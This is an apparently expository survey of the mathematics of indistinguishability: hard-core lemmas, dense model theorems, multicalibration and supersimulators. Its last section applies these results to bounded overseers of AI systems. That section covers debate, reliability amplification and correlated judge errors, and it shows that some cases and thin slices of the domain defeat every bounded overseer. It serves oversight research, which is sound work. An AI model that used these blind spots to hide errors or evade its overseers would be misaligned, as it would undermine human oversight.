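The main counterexample is a sequence of slightly biased coins, such as 10,000 independent coins that each land heads 45% of the time. A model of density $1/1024$ has at least 9,990 bits of entropy. Since at most 10 bits are missing across 10,000 positions, the model's average bias per position is at most $\sqrt{10/10{,}000}$, or about 3.2 percentage points. The coins have a bias of 5 points at every position, so a test that reads a single, suitably chosen position can distinguish them from the model with an advantage of at least 1.8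 points, which means the coins have no good dense model.

A vote over 10,000 tosses easily distinguishes the biased coins from fair ones, since they give about 4,500 heads, plus or minus 50, instead of about 5,000. Constant-depth circuits cannot count this accurately. Impagliazzo and McGuire show that, for long sequences and a suitable small bias, the biased coins are pseudodense for these circuits. We can toss the biased coins in two stages, first setting most positions fairly and then giving the remaining ones a proportionally larger bias. By the switching lemma, the first stage almost always reduces a constant-depth circuit to a few questions about the remaining positions. The bias changes the probability of each answer only slightly, so the circuit accepts biased coins at most $1/\delta$ times as often as fair ones, up to a small error.

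The coins are not even a dense part of a pseudorandom distribution. Constant-depth circuits can compare any two positions, and in a distribution that passes all these comparisons, the number of heads is rarely far from half. So no $\delta$ fraction of that distribution can consistently have too few heads.

A dense part of a pseudorandom distribution need not have a dense model either. Impagliazzo and McGuire show this by sorting positions into a moderate number $K$ of buckets and letting all positions in a bucket share one coin. After the same simplification as before, a constant-depth circuit depends on few positions, which are usually in different buckets, so it can't distinguish the shared coins from independent ones. But selecting the outcomes with the fewest heads produces a bias of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/K}$ in the shared positions. When there are 100 times as many positions as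 buckets, this bias is ten times what independent coins would allow, and too large for any dense model.

Impagliazzo and McGuire also prove that the dense model theorem fails for low-degree polynomials over finite fields. More generally, they show that if the theorem holds for a class with the usual parameters, then a small constant-depth circuit with testers from the class as gates can compute majority. The vote in the duality proof is therefore necessary. Green and Tao avoid it only by accepting the exponential loss that comes with products of testers. Because Impagliazzo derived the dense model theorem from the hard-core lemma, these counterexamples also give settings in which the hard-core lemma is false. Impagliazzo and McGuire believed these were the first such settings on record.

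### Algorithms in place of circuits

Nisan's proof applies only to circuits, which may have useful data built in. Lu, Tsai and Wu show that some built-in data is unavoidable if the proof uses only the fact that a good tester exists for each dense set. Their example uses a random class of $K$ testers, and the possible targets are majority votes of about $1/\varepsilon$ of them. Each such vote correlates with one of its members on any distribution, so it has no hard core. But votes by different groups disagree on many inputs, so an accurate predictor needs built-in data to identify the group. Identifying it takes order $(1/\varepsilon)\log K$ bits, or around 400 for a million testers and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

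Vadhan and Zheng (2013), in *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, start from a stronger assumption. They suppose that an algorithm can find a good tester for any allowed distribution when given access to that distribution. Their method then builds one mixture of testers that does well on all allowed distributions. For the hard-core lemma, the allowed distributions are the $2\delta$-dense ones, and each round has three steps:

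1. Ask for a tester that predicts $g$ well on the current distribution, which is uniform at the start.
2. Slightly reduce the weight of every input on which this tester is right.
3. Replace the result with the nearest $2\delta$-dense distribution, in effect by scaling up all the weights and capping the largest.

The output is an equal mixture of every tester found. In the four-input example, the replies can alternate between $f_1$ and $f_2$ while weight moves from a and b to c and d, and the mixture is then half $f_1$ and half $f_2$.

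The method measures distance by *KL divergence*, which is large when one distribution often produces inputs that another makes very unlikely. Any $2\delta$-dense distribution $V$ has divergence at most $\log(1/2\delta)$ from the uniform distribution. Whenever a tester does clearly worse on $V$ than on the current distribution, the reweighting brings the current distribution closer to $V$. The third step preserves this progress, up to a small approximation error. Since the divergence can't be negative, the testers cannot do much worse on $V$, on average, than they did on the distributions that produced them.

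This takes order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the main factor $\ln(1/2\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1,300, compared with 2,800 for Nisan's sampling step. An earlier algorithm by Freund and Schapire kept a weight for each possible move, which is impractical here because each dense set is a move and the number of dense sets is doubly exponential in $n$. Vadhan and Zheng don't even store the $2^n$ input weights. They use a small circuit to compute the weight of any given input, and keep-or-retry sampling to draw inputs in proportion to their weights.

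The result is a hard-core lemma for ordinary algorithms with the optimal density $2\delta$ and, up to a constant, the smallest number of testers that a black-box proof can use. Suppose one algorithm, given samples from any $2\delta$-dense distribution, predicts the answers on that distribution with advantage $\varepsilon$. Then another algorithm, slower by a polynomial factor, is right on more than a $1-\delta$ fraction of all inputs. The lemma requires an efficient way to generate random inputs together with their correct answers, which is common in cryptography because whoever sets a puzzle usually knows the solution.

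The method also shows that some earlier costs came from the proofs. To simulate a distribution of density $\delta$ to within $\varepsilon$, the loop of Trevisan and colleagues may need $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ testers, while Vadhan and Zheng need order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. For $\delta=1/1024$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 100,000 instead of 10 billion. For a graph in which a $\delta$ share of pairs are edges, the number of groups in weak regularity with error $\sigma$ falls to

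$$\exp\bigl(O\bigl((\delta/\sigma)^2\log(1/\delta)\bigr)\bigr) .$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.005$, the exponent is about 18 up to a constant, compared with $1/\sigma^2=40{,}000$ in the usual bound. Jacob Fox pointed out that this exponent is optimal up to a constant factor.

The dense model theorem holds for algorithms in a weaker form. For circuits, one model $M$ fools every tester of a given size. For algorithms, Vadhan and Zheng show that each tester has a model that fools it, even if the tester can draw its own samples from the model. They also give an algorithm that, with probability at least order $\varepsilon^2$, finds a circuit that generates such a model.

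## Stronger simulators: calibration and supersimulators

The simulator of the regularity theorem only has to be multiaccurate, meaning right on average over the inputs that each tester accepts. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced this condition to the fairness literature in 2018, for predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Multiaccuracy allows errors at one score to cancel errors at another. Suppose each borrower has a 50% chance of repaying, and a bank gives half of them a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1. The scores are right on average over all borrowers, but each score is off by 1/2.

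*Multicalibration* rules this out by applying every test separately at each prediction value. A simulator $h$ is multicalibrated if

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f(x)\,(g(x)-v)\;\big|\;h(x)=v\bigr]\Bigr|\;\le\;\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } f\in F \text{ and every value } v \text{ of } h .$$

The condition exempts any value of $h$ that occurs on less than a small share $\gamma$ of the domain. In the four-input example, the limiting simulator 1, 0, ½, ½ satisfies the condition with $\varepsilon=0$. Its level sets are {a}, {b} and {c, d}. On {c, d} the target averages ½, and neither tester distinguishes c from d. The cruder simulator ¾, ¼, ½, ½ does not satisfy it with $\varepsilon=0$, because it predicts ¾ only on a, where $g$ is 1.

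Rounding the predictions to multiples of $\varepsilon$ leaves only $O(1/\varepsilon)$ level sets, about 20 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. The repeated partition of Reingold and colleagues gave a similar guarantee but could need a table exponential in the number of splits. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan attribute the improvement to merging inputs with nearly the same prediction back into one piece after a correction, which keeps small pieces from accumulating.

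Multicalibration still takes more corrections than multiaccuracy. If a tester detects an error of $\varepsilon$ on a level set containing a $\gamma$ share of the domain, correcting it lowers the mean squared error by only about $\gamma\varepsilon^2$. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues report that a standard algorithm uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ testers, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for multiaccuracy.

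### A hard core in every piece

On a level set $P$ with prediction $v$, the target is indistinguishable from a coin that lands 1 with probability $v$. We can take $v$ to be the exact share of inputs in $P$ where $g=1$. For a yes/no target, splitting the average by the value of $g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[f\,(g-v)\bigr]=v(1-v)\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[f\mid g=1]-\mathbb{E}_P[f\mid g=0]\Bigr).$$

So every tester accepts the 1s and the 0s of $g$ in $P$ at nearly the same rate, with a difference of at most $\varepsilon/(v(1-v))$. Now let $b_P$ be the share of the rarer answer in $P$. Take all the inputs with that answer and an equal number of randomly chosen inputs with the other. On a large piece, the resulting set has size $2b_P|P|$, and no tester predicts $g$ on it with probability much above

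$$\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2v(1-v)} .$$

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan use this to obtain a hard-core lemma with no hardness assumption. Every Boolean function's domain has a partition into $O(1/\varepsilon)$ simple pieces such that each large enough piece $P$ contains a hard-core set of size at least $2b_P|P|$. In the four-input example, $g$ is constant on {a} and on {b}, so their hard cores are empty. On {c, d} the two answers are equally common, so the hard core is the whole piece.

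For an easy function, all the hard cores may be tiny or empty. The guarantee also weakens as a piece becomes less balanced. If $g$ is 1 on only 1% of a piece, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.001 to keep every advantage under 0.05.

Finding a piece on which no tester beats the best constant guess is too weak a condition to replace multicalibration. Suppose $g(x)$ is 1 with probability ¾ when the first bit of $x$ is 0, and always 1 when the first bit is 1. Small circuits can do hardly better than always answering 1, which is right on ⅞ of the inputs. But the tester that outputs the first bit has correlation 1/16 with $g-\tfrac78$, so $g$ is distinguishable from a coin that lands 1 with probability ⅞. A multicalibrated partition separates the two halves. The half where $g$ is always 1 contributes nothing to the hard core, and half of the other half is a hard core, which is a quarter of the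 domain, or $2\delta$ for $\delta=\tfrac18$.

### Gluing the pieces together

To recover the usual hard-core lemma, suppose again that $g$ is $\delta$-hard. A circuit can find the piece $P$ that contains its input and give the more common answer there. This answer is wrong on exactly a $b_P$ fraction of the piece, so by hardness $b_P$ averages at least $\delta$ over the domain. The local hard cores have size $2b_P|P|$, so their union fills at least a $2\delta$ fraction of the domain, which is the optimal density. On the four inputs, $b_P$ averages ¼ and the union is {c, d}, with density ½.

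The original proof glues the hard cores together by choosing a piece with probability proportional to its size and then sampling from that piece's hard core. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues noticed that this can greatly reduce the density. In the earlier domain, the left half consists of coin tosses and 1% of the answers in the right half equal 1. The hard core of the right half covers only 2% of that half, but this method samples from it half the time. Each of its inputs then has 50 times its uniform probability, so the density falls to 2%. Taking the union of the hard cores, or weighting each piece by the size of its hard core, restores the full 51%.

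The proof leaves out very small or very unbalanced pieces, because multicalibration gives no useful bound there. To make this loss harmless, it runs multicalibration with error $\varepsilon^2\delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The number of testers grows as one over the sixth power of the error, so this route to a hard core uses $1/(\varepsilon^{12}\delta^6)$ testers.

### Dense models without pseudorandomness

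Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan treat dense models in the same way. Let $S$ and $V$ be disjoint sets, each with half of the total probability spread evenly over it, and let $f$ be 1 on $S$ and 0 on $V$. A multicalibrated partition for $f$ has $O(1/\varepsilon)$ pieces. In every large enough piece $P$, no tester separates $S\cap P$ from $V\cap P$ with advantage above $\varepsilon/(v(1-v))$, where $v$ is now the share of the piece's probability that comes from $S$. This is the same identity as for hard cores, and it requires no assumption about $S$.

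To return to the ordinary theorem, let $V$ be a separate copy of the whole domain. Build a model of $S$ by choosing each piece as often as a random element of $S$ falls in it, and then drawing a random element of $V$ from that piece. Compared with the uniform distribution, the model raises the probability of an input in $P$ by the factor

$$\frac{\text{share of } S \text{ that lies in } P}{\text{share of } V \text{ that lies in } P} .$$

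If $S$ looks $\delta$-dense even to the circuits that recognise the pieces, this factor is at most about $1/\delta$, so the model is about $\delta$-dense.

In the earlier example, the distribution always produces a, one tester accepts a and b, and another accepts a and c. This distribution had no good model of density ½. Here $S$ is a copy of a, and the partition has one piece with a and its copy and another with b, c and d. The model always produces a and has density ¼. The theorem still gives a perfect model, but only at the density that these testers can verify in combination.

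### A ladder of graph regularity

The formula for multicalibration bounds the error on every large level set. If we average the errors over level sets instead, it matters whether the same tester must be used on all of them or each can have its own. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lee, Lin and Tankala distinguish three conditions and match each with a kind of graph regularity. Up to constant factors, their conditions for yes/no outcomes are as follows, where $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over level sets, weighted by size.

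| Condition | Quantity that must be at most $\varepsilon$ | Regularity of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | $\max_f\,\lvert\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)]\rvert$ | Frieze and Kannan's weak regularity |
| Multicalibration | $\max_f\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\lvert\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)\mid h=v]\rvert$ | Intermediate regularity |
| Strict multicalibration | $\mathbb{E}_v\,\max_f\,\lvert\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)\mid h=v]\rvert$ | Szemerédi's regularity |

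An example from the same paper shows how far apart the last two conditions can be. It has 10,000 inputs in a square of 100 rows and 100 columns. In row $k$, $g$ is 1 on the first $k$ inputs and 0 on the rest, and $h$ predicts $k/100$ throughout. There are 100 testers, and tester $k$ accepts exactly the inputs in row $k$ where $g$ is 1. Each tester can detect errors in only one row, so no tester's total exceeds 0.0025. But when we choose the best tester for each row, the average error is about ⅙.

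For graphs, the testers are cuts, and a partition of the vertices divides the vertex pairs into blocks, one for each pair of groups. Weak regularity allows an excess of edges in one block to cancel a shortage in another. Under intermediate regularity, which this paper introduced, a cut's errors add up over the blocks without cancelling. Szemerédi's condition is stricter because it allows a different cut in every block.

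For yes/no outcomes and small $\varepsilon$, suitably rounding the predictions of a predictor that is multicalibrated to within $\varepsilon^2$ makes it strictly multicalibrated to within $4\varepsilon$. This doesn't give a low-complexity version of Szemerédi's lemma, because rounding merges blocks of similar density, and a merged block no longer consists of all the pairs between two groups of vertices.

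Dwork and Tankala added a result on Szemerédi partitions in the April 2026 version of their property-testing paper. Their algorithm estimates the edge densities between the partition's groups while protecting the privacy of each vertex's connections. It reads a random sample of vertices, whose size does not depend on the graph's. It then scores every candidate table of densities by how many edges in the sample would have to change to fit the table, and picks a table at random, favouring tables that need fewer changes.

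### What ordinary calibration adds

Multicalibration is stronger than some purposes require. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues study multiaccuracy together with ordinary calibration, which only requires that $g$ average about $v$ over the inputs where $h$ predicts $v$.

Multiaccuracy alone can be nearly worthless for prediction. Let $g$ be the majority of three fair bits, and let the testers be all functions of the first two. The first bit agrees with $g$ ¾ of the time. Let $h$ be the majority after flipping the third bit. No tester depends on that bit, so $h$ passes every test with zero error. However, $h$ is right when the first two bits agree and wrong when they differ. Whether $h$ is 0 or 1, $g$ is 1 exactly half the time, so no processing of $h$'s output can predict $g$ better than a coin toss. The loop in the regularity theorem would not produce this $h$, because it builds simulators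 only from testers, but the definition of multiaccuracy allows it. Trevisan and colleagues' bound, that a simulator's error is at most about twice that of the best tester, is exactly tight here.

Adding calibration solves the problem. Suppose we answer 1 when $h(x)\ge\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. If $h$ is calibrated, the advantage of this rule is the average distance of $h$ from ½. If $h$ is also multiaccurate, that distance is at least the advantage of the best tester in the class, so the rule is at least as good as every tester, up to the errors in the two conditions. In the three-bit example, the simulator that predicts 1, 0 or ½ from the first two bits satisfies both conditions, and its rule is right ¾ of the time.

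Calibration also fixes the density of the simulator's hard core. Trevisan and colleagues give each input the weight $|g(x)-h(x)|$, which guarantees only density $\delta$. The 2025 construction uses

$$\frac{|g(x)-h(x)|}{\max\bigl(h(x),\,1-h(x)\bigr)} .$$

If $h$ is calibrated, this is the weighting from the balanced version of the repeated partition, with the level sets of $h$ as the blocks. The density is twice the average of $\min(h,1-h)$, which is at least $\delta$ by hardness, as for $b_P$. For the domain with left and right halves, the density again rises from 26% to 51%.

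To make this distribution hard, the tests must include the same factor, $1/\max(h,1-h)$. Because this factor is fixed and lies between 1 and 2, the loop still needs only on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ testers. Between steps of the loop, the algorithm recalibrates $h$, which lowers the squared error without using any tester. This less demanding combination of weighted tests and calibration does not give a hard core inside every piece, which seems to require multicalibration.

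Hu and Vadhan make a similar saving for targets that output $\ell$ bits. Suppose no small circuit can guess the output $Y$ from the input $X$ with probability above $2^{-k}$. A theorem of Vadhan and Zheng then gives a substitute $Z$ that bounded testers cannot distinguish from $Y$, even when they see $X$, and that no predictor of any size can guess with probability above $2^{-k}$. For one-bit outputs this is equivalent to the hard-core lemma at density $2\delta$, because replacing the outputs on the hard core with coin tosses makes even an unlimited predictor err on a $\delta$ fraction of inputs. Multicalibration gives a simple proof, but with circuit size exponential in the number of possible outputs, $2^\ell$. Hu and Vadhan keep multiaccuracy and require calibration only against particular weight functions, one for each measure of entropy. For the standard measures, the circuit size is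 then polynomial in $2^\ell$, and a single $Z$ works for all of them at once. They also prove that multicalibration, and even multiaccuracy with full calibration, requires circuit size exponential in $2^\ell$. As with every simulator so far, one must fix the size of the testers first, and the simulator is larger than they are.

### Simulators that fool larger testers

Dwork and Tankala reversed the sizes in 2025. Their *supersimulator* theorem is about a judge $A$ who sees a random input $x$ and an answer that comes either from the target or from the simulator. For every target $g$ on $n$-bit strings, every whole number $k$ and every $\varepsilon>0$,

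$$\exists\, s\in\bigl[\,n,\;n^{k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}\bigr]\quad \exists\, h \text{ of size}\le s\quad \forall A \text{ of size}\le s^k:\quad A\text{'s advantage is at most } \varepsilon .$$

So a simulator of size $s$ can fool judges of size $s^{100}$. The size $s$ may depend on $g$, but it lies in a range that is independent of $g$. The ordinary regularity theorem lets us choose $s$ freely, but its simulator is larger than the judges.

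The proof runs the regularity loop with a tester class that grows with the simulator. The loop starts with the constant ½, which has a tiny circuit, and sets $s=n$. If some judge of size $s^k$ distinguishes the current simulator from $g$, the loop adds a small multiple of the corresponding tester, which increases the simulator's size to roughly $s^k$. This size becomes the new $s$, and the search repeats with the larger class. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$, as before, so the loop must stop. The final simulator has size about $s$, and no judge of size $s^k$ can distinguish it from $g$.

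For $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, the squared error starts at $\tfrac14$ and falls by more than $\tfrac1{16}$ with each correction, so there are at most three corrections. Ignoring small overheads, one of the sizes $n$, $n^2$, $n^4$ and $n^8$ must work. Each correction multiplies the exponent by $k$, and the range of possible sizes grows very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac1{10}$, Dwork and Tankala give an upper limit of $n^{10^{300}}$, which is polynomial in $n$ but too large to be useful in practice.

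This does not contradict the lower bound of Trevisan and colleagues on simulator size, because that bound fixes the size before choosing the target. In the earlier numerical example, a polynomial defeats every simulator with a million gates, but a circuit with about 26 billion gates computes it exactly. A simulator of that size can equal the target, so no judge of any size can tell them apart. Defeating larger simulators as well would require a different polynomial with more coefficients.

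A simulator that uses the testers only as black boxes must make at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ calls to them. A supersimulator can make that many calls and still be small, because the testers it calls come from earlier rounds and are much smaller than the ones it finally fools.

The theorem was implicit in a 2021 paper on outcome indistinguishability, which gave the testers the simulator's code, and a related result appeared in cryptography in 2018. Dwork and Tankala point to a similar pattern in machine learning, where minimising squared error over neural networks of a given size produces a multicalibrated predictor, except at a bounded number of sizes. In both cases, accuracy can improve substantially only a limited number of times as size increases.

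Letting the size vary is acceptable when an application can use any size within a known range. Suppose a judge sees $k$ independent samples, all from $D_0$ or all from $D_1$, and has to say which. We want stand-ins for the two distributions on which even an unlimited judge does about as well as a bounded judge does on the originals. An earlier proof by multicalibration needed two size limits for the bounded judge, one for each direction of the comparison, with a ratio of order $k/\varepsilon^6$. Using multiaccuracy and calibration, Dwork and Tankala reduce this to $k/\varepsilon^2$, plus a term that does not grow with the judge's size. For ten samples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the main factor falls from $10^{13}$ to $10^5$. With supersimulators, one size works in both directions. In every version, the two judges' advantages agree to within $k\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 in this example.

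Dwork and Tankala also use supersimulators to prove a theorem about property testing. A property tester receives $m$ random inputs with their answers under an unknown function. With probability at least ⅔, it must accept a function that has the property and reject one that differs from every such function on more than an $\varepsilon$ fraction of inputs. Blais and Yoshida showed in 2019 that a constant number of samples is enough only for properties that depend, roughly, on the function's averages over a fixed partition. An example is being 1 on at least 60% of the inputs that start with 0. Their partition may be hard to compute even when the tester is fast. Dwork and Tankala prove that if the tester is a circuit of size $s$, a circuit of size $2^{O(m)}s$ can compute a suitable partition. Conversely, for a fixed number of parts and fixed $\varepsilon$, a partition computable in size $s$ yields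 a tester of size $O(s)$. To find the partition, they first replace the unknown function with a simulator slightly larger than the tester, and then replace the tester with a simpler one. The simpler tester must behave like the original on answers from that simulator, so it must be indistinguishable from the original to a circuit larger than itself.

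## What indistinguishability implies for a bounded overseer

An *overseer* is a person, model or procedure with limited resources that judges the outputs of another system. To *certify* a property, the overseer must give a verdict with stated bounds on the chance of rejecting outputs that have the property and the chance of accepting outputs that lack it. Indistinguishability limits how small these two error probabilities can be at once.

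### Two worlds and one verdict

Suppose a property holds in a world $W_0$ and fails in a world $W_1$. The overseer receives one random case from one of the worlds, without knowing which, and accepts case $x$ with probability $f(x)$. If the two worlds are ε-indistinguishable to a class that contains $f$, then by definition

$$\mathbb{E}_{W_0}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{W_1}[f]\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an overseer that accepts good cases 99% of the time must accept bad cases at least 98% of the time. It could do almost as well by accepting a random 98.5% of cases without examining them.

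The property may be obvious to a stronger judge. In the four-input example, the target is 1 on c and 0 on d, but no rule based on $f_1$ and $f_2$ can tell c from d, so none can certify that the target is 1 on c.

### More samples

An overseer can usually look at more than one case. Suppose it sees $k$ independent samples, all from $W_0$ or all from $W_1$. The *hybrid argument* starts with $k$ samples from $W_0$ and replaces them one at a time with samples from $W_1$. At each swap, we can fix the other $k-1$ samples at the values that make the overseer's acceptance rate change most. This leaves a test of a single sample, so the swap changes the rate by at most $\varepsilon$, and all $k$ swaps together change it by at most $k\varepsilon$. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) credits this argument to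 Goldwasser and Micali.

To accept good worlds 99% of the time and bad ones at most 5% of the time, the overseer needs a gap of at least 0.94 between its two acceptance rates. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, that takes at least 94 samples. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, no number of samples is enough.

The argument needs the samples to be independent. Suppose each answer in $W_0$ is a fresh coin toss, while in $W_1$ a single toss determines every answer. One answer can't be used to tell $W_0$ from $W_1$, but two answers that disagree rule out $W_1$. An overseer who asks a system related questions and compares its answers can therefore learn things that the bound for independent samples would seem to exclude.

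The class must also still contain the test once the other samples are fixed. Circuits meet this condition because a designer can build the fixed samples in, but a short list of testers may not. For any ten testers on 100-bit strings, some weighting of eleven strings gives every tester exactly its average over the whole domain, because matching ten averages imposes only ten linear conditions. So no tester on the list can distinguish these weighted strings from all $2^{100}$ with one sample. But two draws from the eleven coincide with probability at least 1/11, while two draws from the whole domain almost never do. Once one draw is fixed, checking whether the two are equal becomes a test for one particular string, and the list need not contain such a test.

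The same thing happens with ordinary algorithms, which have no built-in data. Goldreich and Meyer, in *Computational Indistinguishability – Algorithms vs. Circuits*, show that some distribution on a tiny number of strings looks uniform to every efficient algorithm, even though circuits easily tell it apart from the uniform distribution. For any $k$ up to a polynomial in the input length, *Computational Indistinguishability* (1998) gives pairs of distributions that algorithms can tell apart with $k+1$ samples but not with $k$. This cannot happen when algorithms can generate both distributions efficiently, since a tester could then produce the missing samples itself.

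### How many samples are really needed

The figure of 94 samples is a minimum, and the number needed is usually far higher. Geier (2021) proves in *Tight Computational Indistinguishability Bound of Product Distributions* that $k$ samples give an advantage of at most about $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which raises the minimum to about 280. However, this bound covers only circuits a couple of hundred times smaller than those $\varepsilon$ refers to. Geier's matching example compares a world where a flaw is visible in 1% of cases with a world that has no flaws.

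Other differences of the same size are much harder to detect. Marcussen and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that lands heads slightly more often. The number of samples needed to tell them apart grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The table gives both examples for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the error rates above.

| Difference between the worlds | Hybrid bound | Samples needed | $1/d_H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
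| A visible flaw in 1% of cases, against none | 94 | about 300 | 200 |
| Heads 51% of the time, against 50% | 94 | about 39,000 | 20,000 |

The last column uses the *Hellinger distance* $d_H$, given by

$$d_H^2=\tfrac12\sum_x\Bigl(\sqrt{W_0(x)}-\sqrt{W_1(x)}\Bigr)^2 ,$$

which predicts the number of samples an unlimited judge needs, up to a constant factor. For bounded judges, Marcussen and colleagues show that the distance between the closest pair of indistinguishable stand-ins for the two worlds predicts the number in the same way. An overseer can therefore be in either of two very different positions with the same $\varepsilon$, and the single-sample figure does not reveal which.

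### What the overseer can certify

The overseer can always certify the averages of its own tests. About 4,600 independent samples are enough to estimate any such average to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The overseer can then distinguish a pass rate of at least 95% from one of at most 91%. This estimate is all the overseer needs when the goal is to pass the test itself, as when a program must compile or a reply must cite a source.

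The favourable reading of the regularity theorem extends this to decisions. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if an output is sound and 0 if it is not, and let $h$ be a simulator for $g$ with the same average. Approving an unsound output costs 10, holding back a sound one costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. A policy $c$ answers 1 to approve and 0 to hold. If we judge the policy by simulated truths, where $x$ is sound with probability $h(x)$, its expected cost differs from the real one by

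$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(x)-h(x))\,(1-11\,c(x))\bigr]\bigr|\;=\;11\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\bigr]\bigr|\;\le\;11\,\varepsilon$$

for every policy $c$ in the tester class. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ the difference is at most 0.011 per case. An overseer that picks the policy with the lowest simulated cost therefore pays at most 0.022 more per case than the best policy in the class, even if $h$ is wrong about every single output.

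With calibration, the overseer can act as though $h$ were the true probability instead of searching for a policy. Here that means approving when $h(x)$ is at least 10/11. By construction, no policy beats this rule on simulated truths. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) studies a condition called loss outcome indistinguishability, under which the difference in loss between any policy in the class and this rule has nearly the same average on simulated and real truths. The rule's average loss on real truths is therefore at most slightly higher than that of any policy in the class. Earlier work showed that multiaccuracy and calibration together imply this condition, and the 2026 paper proves the converse, so the condition is equivalent in power to the pair.

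This is a strong result, but it covers only average cost and yes/no outcomes, and it compares the rule only with policies in the class. In the four-input example, $h$ is ½ on both c and d, and anyone who could separate those two inputs would do better than the rule. The restriction to yes/no outcomes matters because most of what an overseer of language models reads is generated text. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey, lists efficient and meaningful notions of calibration for many-valued and generated outputs among the open questions.

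Some alignment researchers already rely on the favourable reading. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) design a debate in which one AI breaks a problem into claims and another, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. They prove a version of the regularity theorem for a truth with $|Z|$ possible values, where $|Z|$ is finite. A circuit with on the order of $|Z|^2/\gamma^2$ gates, each of which may consult a test, computes probabilities that no test distinguishes from the truth with advantage greater than $\gamma$. Five yes/no claims have 32 possible combinations of answers, so with $\gamma=0.1$, $|Z|^2/\gamma^2$ is about 100,000. The estimator can therefore be safe from exploitation by the other AI without being able to settle any of the claims.

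Each step of the loop compares the current probabilities with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that their algorithm "cannot be run". They use the loop only to prove that a small estimator exists, and leave finding one to training. The theorem does not guarantee that training will succeed. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the exponential time is probably necessary in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would work.

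### Cases that defeat every overseer

Let the testers be overseers, each judging whether an output is sound. Suppose that every panel of a few thousand overseers, deciding by vote, errs on at least 2% of cases, though different panels may err on different cases. (The panel size comes from Nisan's proof, with $\varepsilon=0.05$.) Then, for any class of overseers, the hard-core lemma guarantees one distribution, 2%-dense in the ordinary one, on which every individual overseer is right at most 55% of the time.

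The lemma provides no way to flag the hard cases, and in general no small circuit can recognise a balanced hard core. A bounded overseer therefore can't count on finding those cases and sending them to someone better.

Voting need not help on the hard cases either, because overseers can all be right on the same half of them and all wrong on the other half. Each overseer then scores 50%, and so does any majority. On {c, d}, for instance, any vote among copies of $f_1$ and $f_2$ gets one of the two inputs wrong. If overseers instead erred independently and were each right 55% of the time, a majority of 1,001 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

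Whether real overseers err together is an empirical question, and reports from alignment researchers suggest that they do. AISI describes human judges' biases as highly correlated across time and between judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. Using models as judges may make this worse, since according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

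In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the human judge is a function that takes a question and returns a distribution over answers. Repeated sampling removes the noise in such a judge but not the systematic error. If a person answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time, but if they answer correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. An oversight scheme therefore needs another way to be robust to systematic error.

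*Reliability amplification*, a proposal from alignment research, faces the same difficulty. Several copies of a system discuss a question, propose actions and vote. If each of three copies fails independently with probability 1%, two or more fail together only about 0.03% of the time. One objection is that the scheme makes the worst questions worse, since the vote fails 65% of the time on a question where each copy fails 60% of the time. The reply is that amplification is meant for failures that can occur at random on any question, such as a copy that has stopped cooperating. Voting does reduce those failures, provided the working copies can recognise one another's good proposals. But the failures in a hard core are tied to particular questions, so the reply does not apply to them.

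Errors that a bounded overseer cannot find are also roughly what an honest system's remaining errors would look like. AISI wants a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate on a question with no certain answer at least returns the model's best guess. Its first suggestion is that small circuits with access to the model should be hardly better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. If such a circuit could spot the model's mistakes, the model would be giving answers that it had the means to identify as wrong.

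### Thin slices

Average assurance gets weaker on small parts of the domain. Suppose an overseer has established that neither its tests nor votes among them can distinguish a system's outputs, over all cases, from a trusted expert's by more than $\varepsilon$. The outputs in a slice that makes up a fraction $\delta$ of the cases are $\delta$-dense in the system's outputs. By the dense model theorem, they look to the overseer's tests like some $\delta$-dense part of the expert's outputs, to within an error of order $\varepsilon/\delta$.

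For $\varepsilon=0.001$, that ratio is 0.1 on a slice of 1%. On a slice of 0.1% it is 1, which gives no assurance because no advantage can exceed 1. The constants make the bound somewhat worse: in the proof by Reingold and colleagues, the votes' advantage is at least $\delta/4$ times the model's error, so the bound on the 1% slice is 0.4.

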